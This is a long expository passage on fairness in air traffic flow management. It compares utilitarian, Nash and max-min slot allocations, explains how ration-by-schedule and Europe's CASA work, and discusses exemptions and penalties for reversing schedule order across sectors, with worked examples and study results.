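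Cao and colleagues later tightened the limit on how much proportional fairness can reduce the total benefit. With two parties, the maximum loss is 6.7% rather than 8.6%. They also show that the loss can be highest when one party's maximum gain is large and all the others' are very small, which is roughly the situation of a large carrier that shares a regulation with a few single-flight operators.

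### Four airlines on two stormy days

By 2012, researchers had spent two decades showing how much optimisation could reduce delays, but the authorities had adopted almost none of their work. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, attribute this to concerns about fairness, because optimisation might have left some airlines worse off than under existing practice.

To see what a fair division would cost, Bertsimas and colleagues took four large US airlines with about 4,000 flights a day between them at 54 airports, and two days on which bad weather disrupted the whole country. They used the Bertsimas–Stock Patterson integer program to find feasible schedules. An airline's utility was the delay it saved relative to schedule order, added up over all its flights, with each minute in the air counting as one and a half. These are the savings for 13 May 2005, in minutes:

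| Airline | Delay under schedule order | Utilitarian | α = 0.5 | Nash | α = 2 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,985 | 0 | 802.5 | 892.5 | 930 | 967.5 |
| 2 | 7,182 | 990 | 862.5 | 922.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
| 3 | 15,239 | 990 | 862.5 | 922.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
| 4 | 10,415 | 2,250 | 1,492.5 | 1,215 | 1,087.5 | 967.5 |
| Total | 46,821 | 4,230 | 4,020 | 3,952.5 | 3,907.5 | 3,870 |

The utilitarian plan cut total delay by 9%, but more than half of the saving went to airline 4 and none to airline 1. Max-min gave all four airlines the same saving, but its total saving was 360 minutes less than the utilitarian plan's 4,230. On 27 July 2006, the utilitarian plan saved two of the airlines 1,537.5 and 1,800 minutes and the other two nothing. Max-min saved each airline 787.5 minutes that day, which reduced the total saving by 5.6%, from 3,337.5 minutes to 3,150.

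Airline 1's gain is exactly zero in the utilitarian column, and the framework allows no negative gains. A plan that only minimised total delay would therefore probably have left the airline worse off than under schedule order. If so, the utilitarian column already includes some protection for the airline, and fairness adds more delay than the table suggests.

The largest saving each airline could have had was nearly the same, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.015 on the first day and 0.007 on the second. The limits above therefore apply. For four parties they work out as follows, next to the prices on 13 May:

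| α | Price of fairness: limit | On 13 May | Price of efficiency: limit | On 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 5.0% | 83% | 17.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 6.6% | 56% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 30% | 7.6% | 32% | 3.9% |
| ∞ | 36% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest α = 2 for four parties, because the two limits are about equal there. They prefer to set α from the worst case rather than past traffic, since airlines would argue over which days to include. That concern is reasonable, but losses on both days were far below the worst case. An authority willing to lose up to a fifth of the savings would have chosen α = 0.5 based on the limits, even though complete equality would have lost 8.5% of them.

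A threshold measured in minutes may be easier to explain to airlines than α. Chen and Hooker describe one by Hooker and Williams, which maximises

(*n* − 1)Δ + sum over parties of the larger of *u* − Δ and the lowest utility

The formula gives priority to parties within Δ of the worst-off, and beyond that only the sum counts. Of the five plans in the table for 13 May, it ranks the utilitarian plan first if Δ is below 120 minutes and the max-min plan first if Δ is above 120. The airlines could therefore argue about whether a two-hour gap, spread over an airline's whole day, is worth correcting. A drawback is that the choice jumps from one extreme to the other at that threshold.

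### Who the parties are

The four-airline study treats airlines as the parties, which leaves single flights like T unprotected. Treating flights equally, on the other hand, gives an airline more weight the more flights it has. The choice can matter more than the choice between Nash and max-min. Suppose that one airline owns both local flights and another owns T, or that the parties are passengers, with 200 on T and 50 on each local flight. The share of days on which T waits is then:

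| Parties and their utility | Utilitarian | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flights, share of days on time | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Two airlines, average share of flights on time | any | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two airlines, number of flights on time per day | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 300 passengers, share of days on time | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

With the same three flights and two sectors, the authority can justify holding T every day or never. Under Nash, two local operators lose weight if they merge, because they then count as one party, and a large airline could gain by registering its flights under several subsidiaries. Under max-min with airlines as parties, the result depends on whether the authority counts each airline's on-time flights or averages over all its flights. Counting favours small airlines, because an operator with one flight needs many more on-time days than a large one to reach the same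 number.

Montlaur and Delgado found that most fairness measures in the air traffic literature compare flights, though measures that compare airlines have become more common. One of these, by Manley and Sherry, divides an airline's share of the delay by its share of the flights and takes the negative logarithm, so zero means the two shares are equal. It accounts for an airline's size but not for differences between airlines in the cost of a minute of delay.

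### Minutes, passengers and exaggerated losses

Bertsimas and colleagues repeated their calculation with passenger delay, so that a minute counted for more on a fuller aircraft. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as airlines 1 and 2, and the utilitarian plan now gave them the whole saving on both days. On 27 July, airline 1's saving fell from 1,537.5 minutes to zero, while airline 4, which had previously saved nothing, saved 200,800 passenger-minutes. The price of fairness also rose. On 13 May, max-min saved 397,800 passenger-minutes, 31% less than the utilitarian plan's 575,700. The loss had been 8.5% when the calculation used flight delay.

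The Nash solution hardly changed when savings were measured in passenger-minutes instead of flight-minutes. With real traffic from 13 May, it saved airline 1 75,900 passenger-minutes, or 85 for each of the 892.5 flight-minutes it had saved before. The ratio is also 85 for airline 2, and it is 136 for airlines 3 and 4. Since 136 is 1.6 times 85, these are almost certainly the same savings multiplied by average passenger load, as the invariance axiom requires. Max-min does not satisfy this axiom. At the same passenger loads, its equal saving of about 99,500 passenger-minutes corresponds to about 1,170 flight-minutes for airlines 1 and 2 and 730 for the other two, whereas it had previously saved each airline 967.5.

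The value of invariance to rescaling depends on whether the authority can compare one airline's gains with another's. Cao and colleagues argue that in air traffic it can, because delay minutes are meaningful in themselves, and that rescaling every airline's maximum to 1 discards this information. They are right about minutes, but monetary costs are harder to compare because only the airline knows what a late arrival costs it. A rule that compares these costs must therefore rely on what the airlines report.

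The through-flight example shows how this works out. Suppose T's airline multiplies its true utility by a factor *c* when it reports to the authority. The same calculation as before now gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *k*^(1/α) × *c*^((α − 1)/α)

With α below 1, T waits less if its airline exaggerates how much it gains from being on time. With two local flights and α = 0.5, claiming four times the true gain cuts T's waiting from 80% of days to 50%. With α above 1, exaggerating makes T wait more, and the airline does better to understate its gain so that it looks worse off. Under max-min, halving the reported gain cuts T's waiting from a half to a third of days. Scaling the reported gain has no effect on T's waiting only when α = 1.

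This doesn't make the Nash solution strategy-proof, because parties can lie about other things, such as their baseline, which is what they would get without an agreement. The Nash solution multiplies the parties' gains over their baselines. If T's airline persuades the authority that T could be on time every other day without an agreement, perhaps by taking a detour, while the local flights' baselines are zero, the product becomes (1/2 − *p*) × *p* × *p*, and T waits on a third of days instead of two-thirds.

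Even an honest baseline can determine the result before bargaining starts. If T and the local flights have been taking turns, each starts with half the days, and nobody can gain unless someone else loses. An individually rational rule must therefore keep this split, no matter how much delay holding T more often could save.

The four-airline study takes schedule order as its baseline because the US debate was about moving away from it. Each airline therefore keeps whatever advantage schedule order gives it, and the airlines share only the improvement. Under max-min on 13 May, airlines 2 and 3 each saved 967.5 minutes, but this was 13% of airline 2's original delay and 6% of airline 3's, so an authority that compared percentages would have judged the plan unequal.

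### Inequality indices

An authority could instead choose the plan with the least inequality. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) names the Gini coefficient as by far the most popular measure. It takes the average difference between all pairs of utilities and divides by twice the mean *ū*:

*G* = (sum over all *i* and *j* of |*u_i* − *u_j*|) / (2*n*²*ū*)

It is 0 when all parties have the same amount and approaches 1 when one of many parties has everything. It satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition, under which moving some utility from a better-off party to a worse-off one never makes the outcome rank as worse. Max-min and alpha-fairness also satisfy this condition, but Kalai–Smorodinsky does not.

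However, an index of this kind can improve when the worst-off party loses. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two outcomes for three parties, (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.45, 0.55, 0.72). The second has a lower total and leaves the worst-off party with less, so it is worse under the max-min criterion. Yet its Gini coefficient is lower, at 0.105 against 0.111, because the best-off party is less far ahead of the others. The second outcome is also more equal by the standard deviation, the gap between highest and lowest, and several other common indices. The outcome with the lowest Gini index need not be Pareto optimal, which *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) attributes to the division by total utility.

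By this measure, the best plan may be one that helps nobody. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) points out that an outcome in which every patient has no chance of a transplant has a Gini coefficient of 0. On 13 May, plain schedule order would likewise have scored as well as max-min, because all four savings would have been equal under either plan, at zero under schedule order and 967.5 minutes under max-min.

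The index also depends on whether the authority applies it to savings or to delays. Max-min gives the airlines equal savings, which lowers their average total delay but leaves the gaps between their totals unchanged, so the Gini coefficient of the delays rises from 0.148 under schedule order to 0.161. An airline that opposed the plan could cite that increase. Indices like these are more useful for describing a plan that the authority has chosen on other grounds than for choosing one.

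### Flights against passengers at Paris

Montlaur and Delgado's study of Paris Charles de Gaulle instead measures fairness by closeness to schedule order. It covers 285 arrivals on the morning of 12 September 2014, with the landing rate cut from 80 an hour to 40 for two hours. The model minimises a weighted sum of total delay and deviation from schedule order, first with both measured for flights and then with both measured for passengers. For flights, the deviation is the total number of minutes by which arrivals differ from their times under schedule order.

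A small gain in fairness added little delay when flights were the unit. The schedule with the least delay, including knock-on delay, had a total of 2,553 minutes and deviated from schedule order by 2,027. Reducing that deviation by 32% added less than 4% to the delay, while following schedule order exactly added 48%. When passengers were the unit, a similar reduction in deviation added 20% to the delay, and following schedule order exactly raised it to 589,102 passenger-minutes, about two and a half times the minimum of 239,594.

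Optimising for flights alone left passengers with at least 79% more delay than necessary. Optimising for passengers left total flight delay between 3,406 and 3,901 minutes, close to the 3,775 minutes under schedule order. An authority that now uses schedule order could therefore save passengers a lot of time without making flights much later overall, if it knew passengers' connections. Montlaur and Delgado had to simulate this information, filling each aircraft to between 60% and 95% of its seats and estimating missed connections from statistics on a day of real itineraries.

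Their prices of fairness are not comparable with those in the four-airline study, because they express the loss as a percentage of the delay, while Bertsimas and colleagues express it as a percentage of the savings. On 13 May 2005, max-min fairness reduced the savings by 360 minutes, or 8.5%, but this would have added only 0.8% to the remaining delay.

Measuring fairness by deviation also hides who gains and who loses. A flight that lands ten minutes earlier than under schedule order adds as much to the total as one that lands ten minutes later. A plan that gives all the later slots to one airline can score the same as a plan that spreads them over twenty airlines. Montlaur and Delgado leave the distribution among airlines to future work.

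## Giving out slots in schedule order

The four-airline study and the Paris study both measured their plans against schedule order, which the FAA already applies through ration-by-schedule.

### How the rule works

The procedure has three steps:

1. List the flights by their originally scheduled times.
2. Take out the exempt flights, such as those already in the air, and give each the earliest slot it can use.
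3. Go down the rest of the list and give each flight the earliest free slot that is not before its scheduled time.

If none of the six flights in the running example is exempt, they get the timetable-order schedule from before, with delays of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 minutes.

The list includes cancelled flights and flights that are late for other reasons. If B1 has a mechanical fault and cannot reach the sector before 9:40, it still gets the 9:10 slot. The slot belongs to airline B, which may use it for another flight. If none of B's flights can make 9:10, the FAA fills the gap through compression.

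### The longest delay is as short as possible

In *Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs*, Ball, Hoffman and Vossen (2002) prove that ration-by-schedule minimizes the longest delay, then the next longest, and so on. This is max-min fairness applied to individual flights. Vossen and Ball (2006) published the journal article of the same title without Hoffman, which may be why the result is sometimes credited to them alone.

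The proof rests on swapping pairs of flights. Suppose a schedule sends a later flight *g* ahead of an earlier flight *f*. Flight *f* is due at time *d_f* and *g* at the later time *d_g*, but *g* has slot *s* and *f* has the later slot *t*. Since *f* is due before *g*, it can also use slot *s*, so the two flights can swap:

| | Delay of *f* | Delay of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | *t* − *d_f* | *s* − *d_g* |
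| After the swap | *s* − *d_f* | *t* − *d_g* |

The longest of these four delays is *t* − *d_f*, because it combines the later slot with the earlier due time. The swap removes this delay, and both new delays are shorter than it, while the total stays the same. Any schedule with a reversal can therefore be improved, and so can any schedule that leaves a slot empty while a flight that could use it waits. Because there are finitely many schedules, the improvements must end, and they can end only at timetable order.

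In the earlier schedule that put B1 last, B1 had the longest delay, 45 minutes. Swapping B1 with A2 cuts the longest delay to 40 minutes, then swapping A2 with B2 cuts it to 30, and swapping B2 with A3 cuts it to 25. The flights are then in timetable order.

Shortening one flight's delay therefore always pushes another flight's delay above the first flight's original delay. For example, if C1 moves up to 9:20, its delay falls from 15 minutes to five, but A2 then waits 20 minutes.

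The same schedule results if the authority fills the slots one at a time and gives each to the flight furthest behind its timetable. At 9:20, A2 is ten minutes late, C1 is five minutes late and B2 is on time, so A2 gets the slot. Ball and colleagues show that the two rules always produce the same schedule for a single airport. A member of a joint working group of the FAA and the airlines had proposed the second rule for en route airspace, where a flight may already have been delayed elsewhere.

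The theorem's guarantee applies to individual flights and does not extend to airlines. In the example, airline A's flights wait 11.7 minutes on average, B's wait 12.5, and C's only flight waits 15.

### Grover–Jack and the double penalty

Before ration-by-schedule, the FAA used a procedure called Grover–Jack. It also assigned flights to the available slots in order, but it ordered them by the airlines' most recent estimates of their arrival times. Butler examines the consequences in a thesis written while the FAA was still using the procedure, *Optimization Model with Fairness Objective for Air Traffic Management* (1998).

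In Butler's example, eleven flights are due at an airport that can land one every ten minutes. Flight 1 is due at 7:00, but a mechanical fault will make it 30 minutes late. When its airline reports this, Grover–Jack moves the flight down the list to 7:30. The flights now ahead of it take the slots through 8:00, so flight 1 lands at 8:10. The fault delays it by 30 minutes and the program adds another 40, which airlines called the double penalty.

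Had the airline kept quiet until the FAA had given out the slots, it would have received the slots at 7:00, 7:10, 8:00 and 8:40 for its four flights, and could then have rearranged them. Under ration-by-schedule it gets those four slots whether it reports the fault or not:

| Flight | Scheduled | Can land from | Grover–Jack, fault reported | Ration-by-schedule, after rearranging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
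| 1 | 7:00 | 7:30 | 8:10 | 8:00 |
| 2 | 7:00 | 7:00 | 7:00 | 7:00 |
| 7 | 7:10 | 7:10 | 7:50 | 7:10 |
| 11 | 8:30 | 8:30 | 8:40 | 8:40 |

This airline loses 50 minutes by being honest under Grover–Jack, mostly on flight 7, which has nothing wrong with it. Its competitors gain those 50 minutes, because five of their flights each land ten minutes earlier.

Cancellations had a similar effect. In a milder version of the example, with a landing every five minutes, the airline cancels flight 1 and Grover–Jack moves later flights up to fill the gap. Total delay falls from 85 minutes to 50, but the airline saves only 10 of those 35 minutes and its competitors save the other 25.

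Airlines responded by holding information back. Ball and colleagues write that the FAA was planning its programs with old data full of omissions, duplicates and errors. Because of the secrecy, slots went to flights that were not coming, so capacity was wasted as well as badly shared.

Ranking flights by the published timetable removed airlines' reason to withhold information at this stage. Vossen and Ball stress in *Fair Allocation Concepts in Air Traffic Management* that nothing an airline reports about the status of its flights affects the allocation. This makes the rule strategy-proof for such reports. Deciding what to do with a slot after an airline gives it up is a separate problem, and airlines may still have reasons to misreport there.

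Jensen (1999) records that trials of the new program began at two airports on 23 January 1998 and spread to two more on 28 April.

### First planned, first served in Europe

The European rule looks almost the same. Hoang and Delahaye write it as a formula. If the slots are numbered from 0 and evenly spaced, then

slot number of a flight = the larger of (previous flight's slot number + 1) and (planned entry time − start of the list) / spacing, rounded up

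C1 is planned for 15 minutes after the start, and 15/10 rounds up to 2. But A2 already has slot 2, so C1 gets slot 3, at 9:30. The other five flights also get the same slots as under ration-by-schedule.

The difference is where the times come from. Under the current procedures of EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, filing a flight plan counts as requesting a slot (Pierre, 2025, *ATFCM Operations Manual*). CASA then ranks flights by when they expect to cross the restricted location. The airline supplies the flight plan and can amend it on the day, so an airline that reports a delay early may move its own flight down the list, much as under Grover–Jack.

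Slots stay provisional until two hours before a flight's planned departure from the gate, and CASA reshuffles them as new flight plans arrive. If the airline changes the flight's plan after that, the flight may have to take a later slot. CASA holds back about one slot in twenty at busy locations for flights whose plans change late, which reduces the double penalty but doesn't eliminate it.

A European airline also has less control over a slot that it gives up. When an airline cancels a flight, CASA uses the gap to improve other flights' slots without compensating the airline. Pierre urges airlines to cancel early because everyone benefits, but the airline that cancels gets only part of that benefit, as in Butler's example. To guard against airlines holding slots they won't use, the Network Manager can set a delay threshold for a regulation. An airline whose flight would wait longer than that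 must confirm within 20 minutes that it still wants to fly, or CASA releases the slot.

CASA also sometimes departs from strict order. Each flight has a priority factor, and when two flights compete for one slot, the flight with the higher factor gets it. Every minute, CASA searches for better slots for flights that already have a slot.

### Delay in the wrong place

Neither version of the rule accounts for the cost of delay. In the six-flight example, C1 waits 15 minutes at a cost of €100 a minute. If C1 and A2 swapped slots, airline C would save €1,000 and airline A would lose €200.

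How much this matters depends on who owns the flights. If C1 belonged to airline A, the airline would hold both slots and make the swap itself. Ball and colleagues defend the US system on these grounds, since airlines already know about the connections, crews and aircraft rotations that the FAA would have to consider. But this does not help an operator with a single flight in the program. In simulations in *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026), letting airlines trade with each other lowered the total cost of delays and cancellations.

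Schedule order also works less well in long programs. Delays build up towards the end of the queue, and an airline may be better off cancelling a flight that would be delayed by more than about two hours. An airline whose flights come late in the program may therefore get its full number of slots but find few of them worth using.

### Exempt flights

The authority exempts flights that have already taken off, because it can no longer hold them on the ground. It often exempts flights from distant airports too, because a flight from the opposite coast would have to serve its ground delay five or six hours before landing, when the forecast is still uncertain. In Europe, the Network Manager can similarly exempt a flow of traffic from a regulation, and the flights in that flow then appear in the slot list with no delay.

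However, exempting some flights hardly changes the total delay, so the other flights have to absorb the delay that the exempt ones avoid. Suppose A3 is a long-haul flight with an exemption. It takes the 9:30 slot, and C1 and B2 each move back by ten minutes. Airline A gains 20 minutes, and airlines B and C lose ten each. If this happens in every program, airlines that fly mostly short routes bear more delay than they would if all slots were given out in schedule order.

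In *A General Approach to Equity in Traffic Flow Management* (2003), Vossen, Ball and colleagues measured this bias in eight ground delay programs at Boston's Logan airport between January and April 2001. They compared each airline's average delay per flight under the exemptions in effect with its average under an allocation without exemptions, which they treated as the ideal. The exemptions added an average of 11.7 minutes per flight for one major carrier and 18.2 minutes for a smaller one.

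They then tried to bring the allocation back towards the ideal. Exempt flights keep their slots, but those slots now count towards their airline's share. The model chooses the remaining slots to minimise

sum over airlines and *k* of (number of the airline's *k*-th slot − number of its *k*-th slot in the ideal)²

In the example, the ideal gives airline A the first, third and sixth slots, B the second and fifth, and C the fourth. A3's exemption fixes the fourth slot for airline A. The sum is smallest when A also gets the first and sixth, B gets the second and fifth, and C gets the third. These are the resulting delays in minutes:

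| Flight | No exemptions | A3 exempt | A3 exempt, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A2 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| C1 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| B2 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| A3 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Airline A | 35 | 15 | 45 |
| Airline B | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| Airline C | 15 | 25 | 5 |

The correction halves the gaps between the airlines' totals and the ideal. With so few slots, it also overshoots, and A2 now waits 40 minutes because another of its airline's flights was exempt.

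At Boston, the correction reduced the bias from 11.7 minutes per flight to 3.4 for the major carrier and from 18.2 to 5.4 for the smaller one. The distribution of delays across all flights changed little. One medium-sized carrier fared like airline A in the example. About 60% of its flights were exempt, and it had only about 18 flights in each program. The model therefore had few flights on which to place the delay that the exempt flights had avoided, and many more of them waited around three hours or longer. Vossen and colleagues note that the model could include a cap on the longest delay.

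A simpler method also removed much of the bias. Vossen and Ball gave each airline a fixed list of priorities based on the timetable and offered each slot to the airline with the highest remaining priority that could use it. This reduced the two biases to about five and seven minutes.

Eight programs at one airport are too few to show whether these carriers lose overall. An airline with many short flights into Boston may have many long ones into Los Angeles, and Vossen and colleagues ask whether the differences average out across the country. Revisions make any imbalance harder to correct, because each time the FAA extends a program, more flights have taken off and fewer are left to adjust. Airlines can also swap slots between their long and short flights, so a correction based on distance could have unintended effects.

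### What a place in the timetable is worth

Because slots follow the timetable, an airline gets a slot for every flight it lists, even one that never flies. Suppose airline A lists an extra flight at 9:04 in the six-flight example. The extra flight gets the 9:10 slot, and the flights behind it move back ten minutes. Airline A then cancels the extra flight, moves A2 into the 9:10 slot and A3 into A2's slot at 9:30, and leaves the last slot, at 10:00, empty. Airline A's total delay falls from 35 minutes to five. B1, C1 and B2 each wait ten minutes longer, which costs airline B €400 and airline C €1,000.

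The US Department of Transportation noted this danger, along with the incentive to create extra flights, in a 1996 memo quoted by Schummer and Vohra. The trick is harder in practice than in the example, because the airline must publish the flight long before it knows when the weather will be bad. But an airline can gain in the same way without trickery, since running two small aircraft an hour gives it twice as many claims as carrying the same passengers on one large aircraft.

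The rule works poorly for operators outside the timetable. Private and business flights mostly belong to independent owners, and Vossen and colleagues leave open whether an allocation between airlines should treat them all as one party. Pop-up flights, which join after the FAA has planned the program, receive about the same delay as others due at that time, but the FAA does not count them against their airline's share. An airline that regularly added flights late could therefore gain an advantage, much as it could from exemptions.

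### Why the airlines accept it

Airline staff and FAA traffic managers developed the rule in long war-gaming sessions, and its max-min property was proved later. Ball and colleagues report that airlines generally agree it is a fair way to ration arrivals. Vossen and colleagues find it remarkable that such practical exercises produced a rule with well-studied properties, but add that these properties may be why the airlines could agree on it.

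Schedule order is also easy to predict and check. An airline that knows the timetable, the exemptions and the landing rate can work out every flight's slot without having to trust the authority's or a competitor's estimate of what a delay costs. The FAA also has a duty to treat flights equally, which would be harder to reconcile with a ranking by cost or passenger numbers.

Some evidence also suggests that putting earlier flights first does not favour particular airlines. Vossen and Ball compared ration-by-schedule with a lottery for programs at New York's LaGuardia airport in the first four months of 2001. In the lottery, an airline's chance of getting each slot was proportional to the number of flights it had waiting, so early flights had no priority. The airlines' delays differed between the two methods on individual days, but their shares were similar over the whole period and no airline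 consistently benefited.

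## Keeping schedule order across several sectors and airports

Ration-by-schedule makes a separate list of flights for each airport. On a stormy day, several ground delay programs and airspace flow programs may run at once, and the same flight can appear on more than one list. Each list follows the timetable, but an aircraft's slots on different lists may be incompatible, because the aircraft needs time to fly between places and time on the ground before its next departure.

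### A sector that feeds Boston and LaGuardia

Bertsimas and Gupta illustrate the conflict with a constrained stretch of airspace that feeds Boston, which has its own reduced landing rate, and LaGuardia, which has no restriction. In a small version with four flights, suppose the sector takes one flight every ten minutes from 9:00, Boston lands one every 30 minutes from 9:30, and every flight takes 30 minutes to get from the sector to its airport.

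| Flight | Due at the sector | Slot on the sector's list | Landing slot on Boston's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS1 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:30 |
| BOS2 | 9:05 | 9:10 | 10:00 |
| LGA1 | 9:10 | 9:20 | – |
| LGA2 | 9:15 | 9:30 | – |

With its 9:10 slot, BOS2 would reach Boston at 9:40, 20 minutes before the airport has room for it. To land at 10:00 without circling, it has to cross the sector at 9:30, but that slot belongs to LGA2.

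The authority could keep the order in the sector and hold every flight on the ground, so that both LaGuardia flights wait until BOS2 has gone through at 9:30. It could let BOS2 cross at 9:10 and circle for 20 minutes. Or it could send the LaGuardia flights ahead. These are the delays in minutes:

| Flight | Order kept, ground delay only | Order kept, BOS2 circles | LaGuardia flights first |
|---|---|---|---|
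| BOS1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BOS2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| LGA1 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| LGA2 | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 50 | 30 |

BOS2 waits 25 minutes in every case because Boston is its real bottleneck. Sending the LaGuardia flights first therefore helps them without delaying BOS2 further, but it breaks the sector's schedule order twice.

Connections cause similar trouble. If the aircraft flying BOS2 goes on to Chicago, its next flight may have an early slot in a program there while the aircraft is still waiting to reach Boston. Keeping strict order at Chicago would delay every flight behind that one on the list.

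Traffic managers usually give the schedule order at a congested airport priority over other constraints, according to *Efficiency and Fairness in Unmanned Air Traffic Flow Management* (Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021). In the example, this leads to the third schedule. The practice works because airports are usually the tightest bottlenecks, but it offers less guidance for a flight that crosses several sectors that are about equally full.

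Serving flights at each sector in the order they arrive can penalize a delayed flight repeatedly. A flight that waits 20 minutes for the first sector reaches the second late, joins the back of that queue, and does the same at the third. Chin and colleagues note that ranking flights by their original time at each sector reduces this penalty.

### Penalties for reversals and overtaking

A network schedule can't sensibly keep every order, so Bertsimas and Gupta add a penalty for breaking it to the integer program that minimises total delay cost. One version penalises each reversal, and another penalises each period of overtaking.

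Both penalties use the program's existing variables, which equal 1 once a flight has reached a place and 0 before. For LGA1 and BOS2 at the sector, with the LaGuardia flights first, they look like this:

| Has it reached the sector yet? | 9:00 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGA1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BOS2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The timetable puts BOS2 first, so any 1 in the bottom row reveals a reversal, and the sum of the row gives the overtaking, here two periods. LGA2 passes BOS2 by one period. The schedule therefore contains two reversals and three periods of overtaking. With the first kind of penalty the program minimises

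total delay cost + λ × number of reversals

where λ is the cost that the authority puts on one reversal.

A high λ can do harm. Suppose that ten minutes of ground delay count as 1 and ten minutes in the air as 2. The third schedule then costs 3 + 2λ, and the one in which BOS2 circles costs 7. With any λ above 2, the program makes BOS2 circle for 20 minutes, burning fuel, and delays both LaGuardia flights to preserve a sector order that does not benefit BOS2. An authority can avoid this by counting reversals only at airports, since each airport in the example receives its own flights in timetable order.

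The penalty makes a large difference for the through-flight T, which crosses *k* full sectors and meets one local flight in each. Suppose the timetable puts T just ahead of the local flights. Holding T for one period adds 1 + *k*λ to the total of delay and penalties, because every local flight overtakes it, while letting it through adds *k*. T therefore leaves on time whenever λ exceeds (*k* − 1)/*k*, so λ = 1 protects it however many sectors it crosses. But total delay is then *k* periods a day, compared with an average of (*k* + 1)/2 under max-min.

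If the timetable instead puts T just behind the local flights, holding it causes no reversals and T waits every day. A one-minute difference in the published times can determine whether T waits every day for a whole season, so airlines have a reason to choose those times carefully.

### What keeping the order costs

On US traffic, Bertsimas and Gupta used a penalty to cut reversals from roughly 500–900 a day to fewer than 100, which raised the delay cost by at most 10%. Removing nearly all overtaking at 25 airports raised it by 13% to 41%.

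Without a penalty, the schedules had saved about 23% of the actual delay. If cost is proportional to minutes of delay, a 10% increase still leaves delay about 15% below what airlines experienced, whereas a 41% increase takes it above that level. The authority can therefore keep most of the schedule order and most of the saving, but removing the last few deviations from that order could eliminate the saving. In a second stage, airlines exchange some of the slots they have received.

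Hamdan, Cheaitou and colleagues (2021), in *Central authority controlled air traffic flow management*, measured how much of the order an authority can restore for free when schedules tie on total delay. They generated six networks at random, with 25 airports, 100 sectors and between 1,000 and 3,000 scheduled flights, and varied the penalty for each 15-minute period of overtaking. These are the total periods of overtaking:

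| Network | No penalty | €1 | €92 | €4,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,274 | 1,151 | 264 | 32 |
| 2 | 356 | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,883 | 1,113 | 373 | 1 |
| 4 | 949 | 200 | 166 | 0 |
| 5 | 62,680 | 3,085 | 101 | 0 |
| 6 | 8,292 | 5,583 | 359 | 0 |

A penalty of €1 did not change the totals for delay, rerouting, diversion and cancellation, but it removed 95% of the overtaking in network 5. The overtaking it removed must have been accidental, the result of ties between equally costly schedules. A penalty of €92 removed about 80% or more of the overtaking in every network and raised the total cost by no more than about 5%. The networks are artificial, with capacities drawn at random, so these amounts may not carry over to real traffic. But ties probably occur there too, so an authority that minimises delay has little reason to leave out a small penalty.

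As a side effect, the largest penalty raised the number of cancelled flights in network 6 from 13 to 16. The model doesn't count a cancelled flight as overtaken, so cancelling a flight that many others would pass can look fairer than letting it fly late. Hamdan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the penalty small.

### Delay beyond the worst queue

Barnhart, Bertsimas, Caramanis and Fearing (2012), in *Equitable and Efficient Coordination in Traffic Flow Management*, measure fairness without counting who goes ahead of whom. They ask how long each flight would have waited if only one of the places on its route had been congested, and take the worst case as the delay its airline ought to expect. Only delay beyond that point counts as unfair. Chin and colleagues call the measure time-order deviation and calculate it in three steps:

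1. For each sector and airport on the flight's route, work out its delay under first scheduled, first served, as if that place were the only one with limited capacity.
2. Take the largest of these delays as the flight's expected delay.
3. Subtract the expected delay from the flight's actual delay. If the result is negative, count it as zero.

The sector alone would delay BOS2 by 5 minutes and Boston alone would delay it by 25, so its expected delay is 25 minutes. The expected delay is 10 minutes for LGA1 and 15 minutes for LGA2.

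Barnhart and colleagues wrote an integer program that minimises the deviation directly. A second model, with a penalty that grows exponentially as a flight falls further behind, solved far faster and compared well in how it balanced delay and fairness. Like the exponent 1 + ε, this penalty spreads delay over more flights. If it is steep enough, the longest delay outweighs all the others in the sum, so minimising the sum at a single airport produces timetable order. Such a penalty therefore extends the max-min property of schedule order to the network, even where the authority cannot keep the order itself.

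Barnhart and colleagues estimate that coordinating programs in this way could save $25 million to $50 million a year across the US system. That is small compared with the total cost of US delays, but the savings would come only from reconciling conflicting programs, without new runways or controllers.

### Opposite verdicts on the same schedule

The two measures can rank schedules in opposite ways. This is how they judge the three solutions to the Boston and LaGuardia conflict:

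| | Order kept, ground delay only | Order kept, BOS2 circles | LaGuardia flights first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals at the sector | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Time-order deviation, minutes | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total delay, minutes | 90 | 50 | 30 |

The schedule with 90 minutes of delay is perfectly fair when measured by the number of reversals, and the one with 30 minutes is the least fair. But the 90-minute schedule is the only unfair one when measured by time-order deviation, because each LaGuardia flight waits 20 minutes longer than its own queue requires.

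Time-order deviation seems the better guide in this case, but it protects T less. When the timetable puts T just ahead of the local flights, T's expected delay is zero, and holding it for one period creates one period of deviation no matter how many sectors it crosses. If deviation has a weight of λ, holding T adds 1 + λ to the total that the program minimizes and letting it through adds *k*, so T leaves on time only if λ exceeds *k* − 1. A flight that crosses ten full sectors needs a weight above nine, whereas a weight of one was enough with a penalty on reversals.

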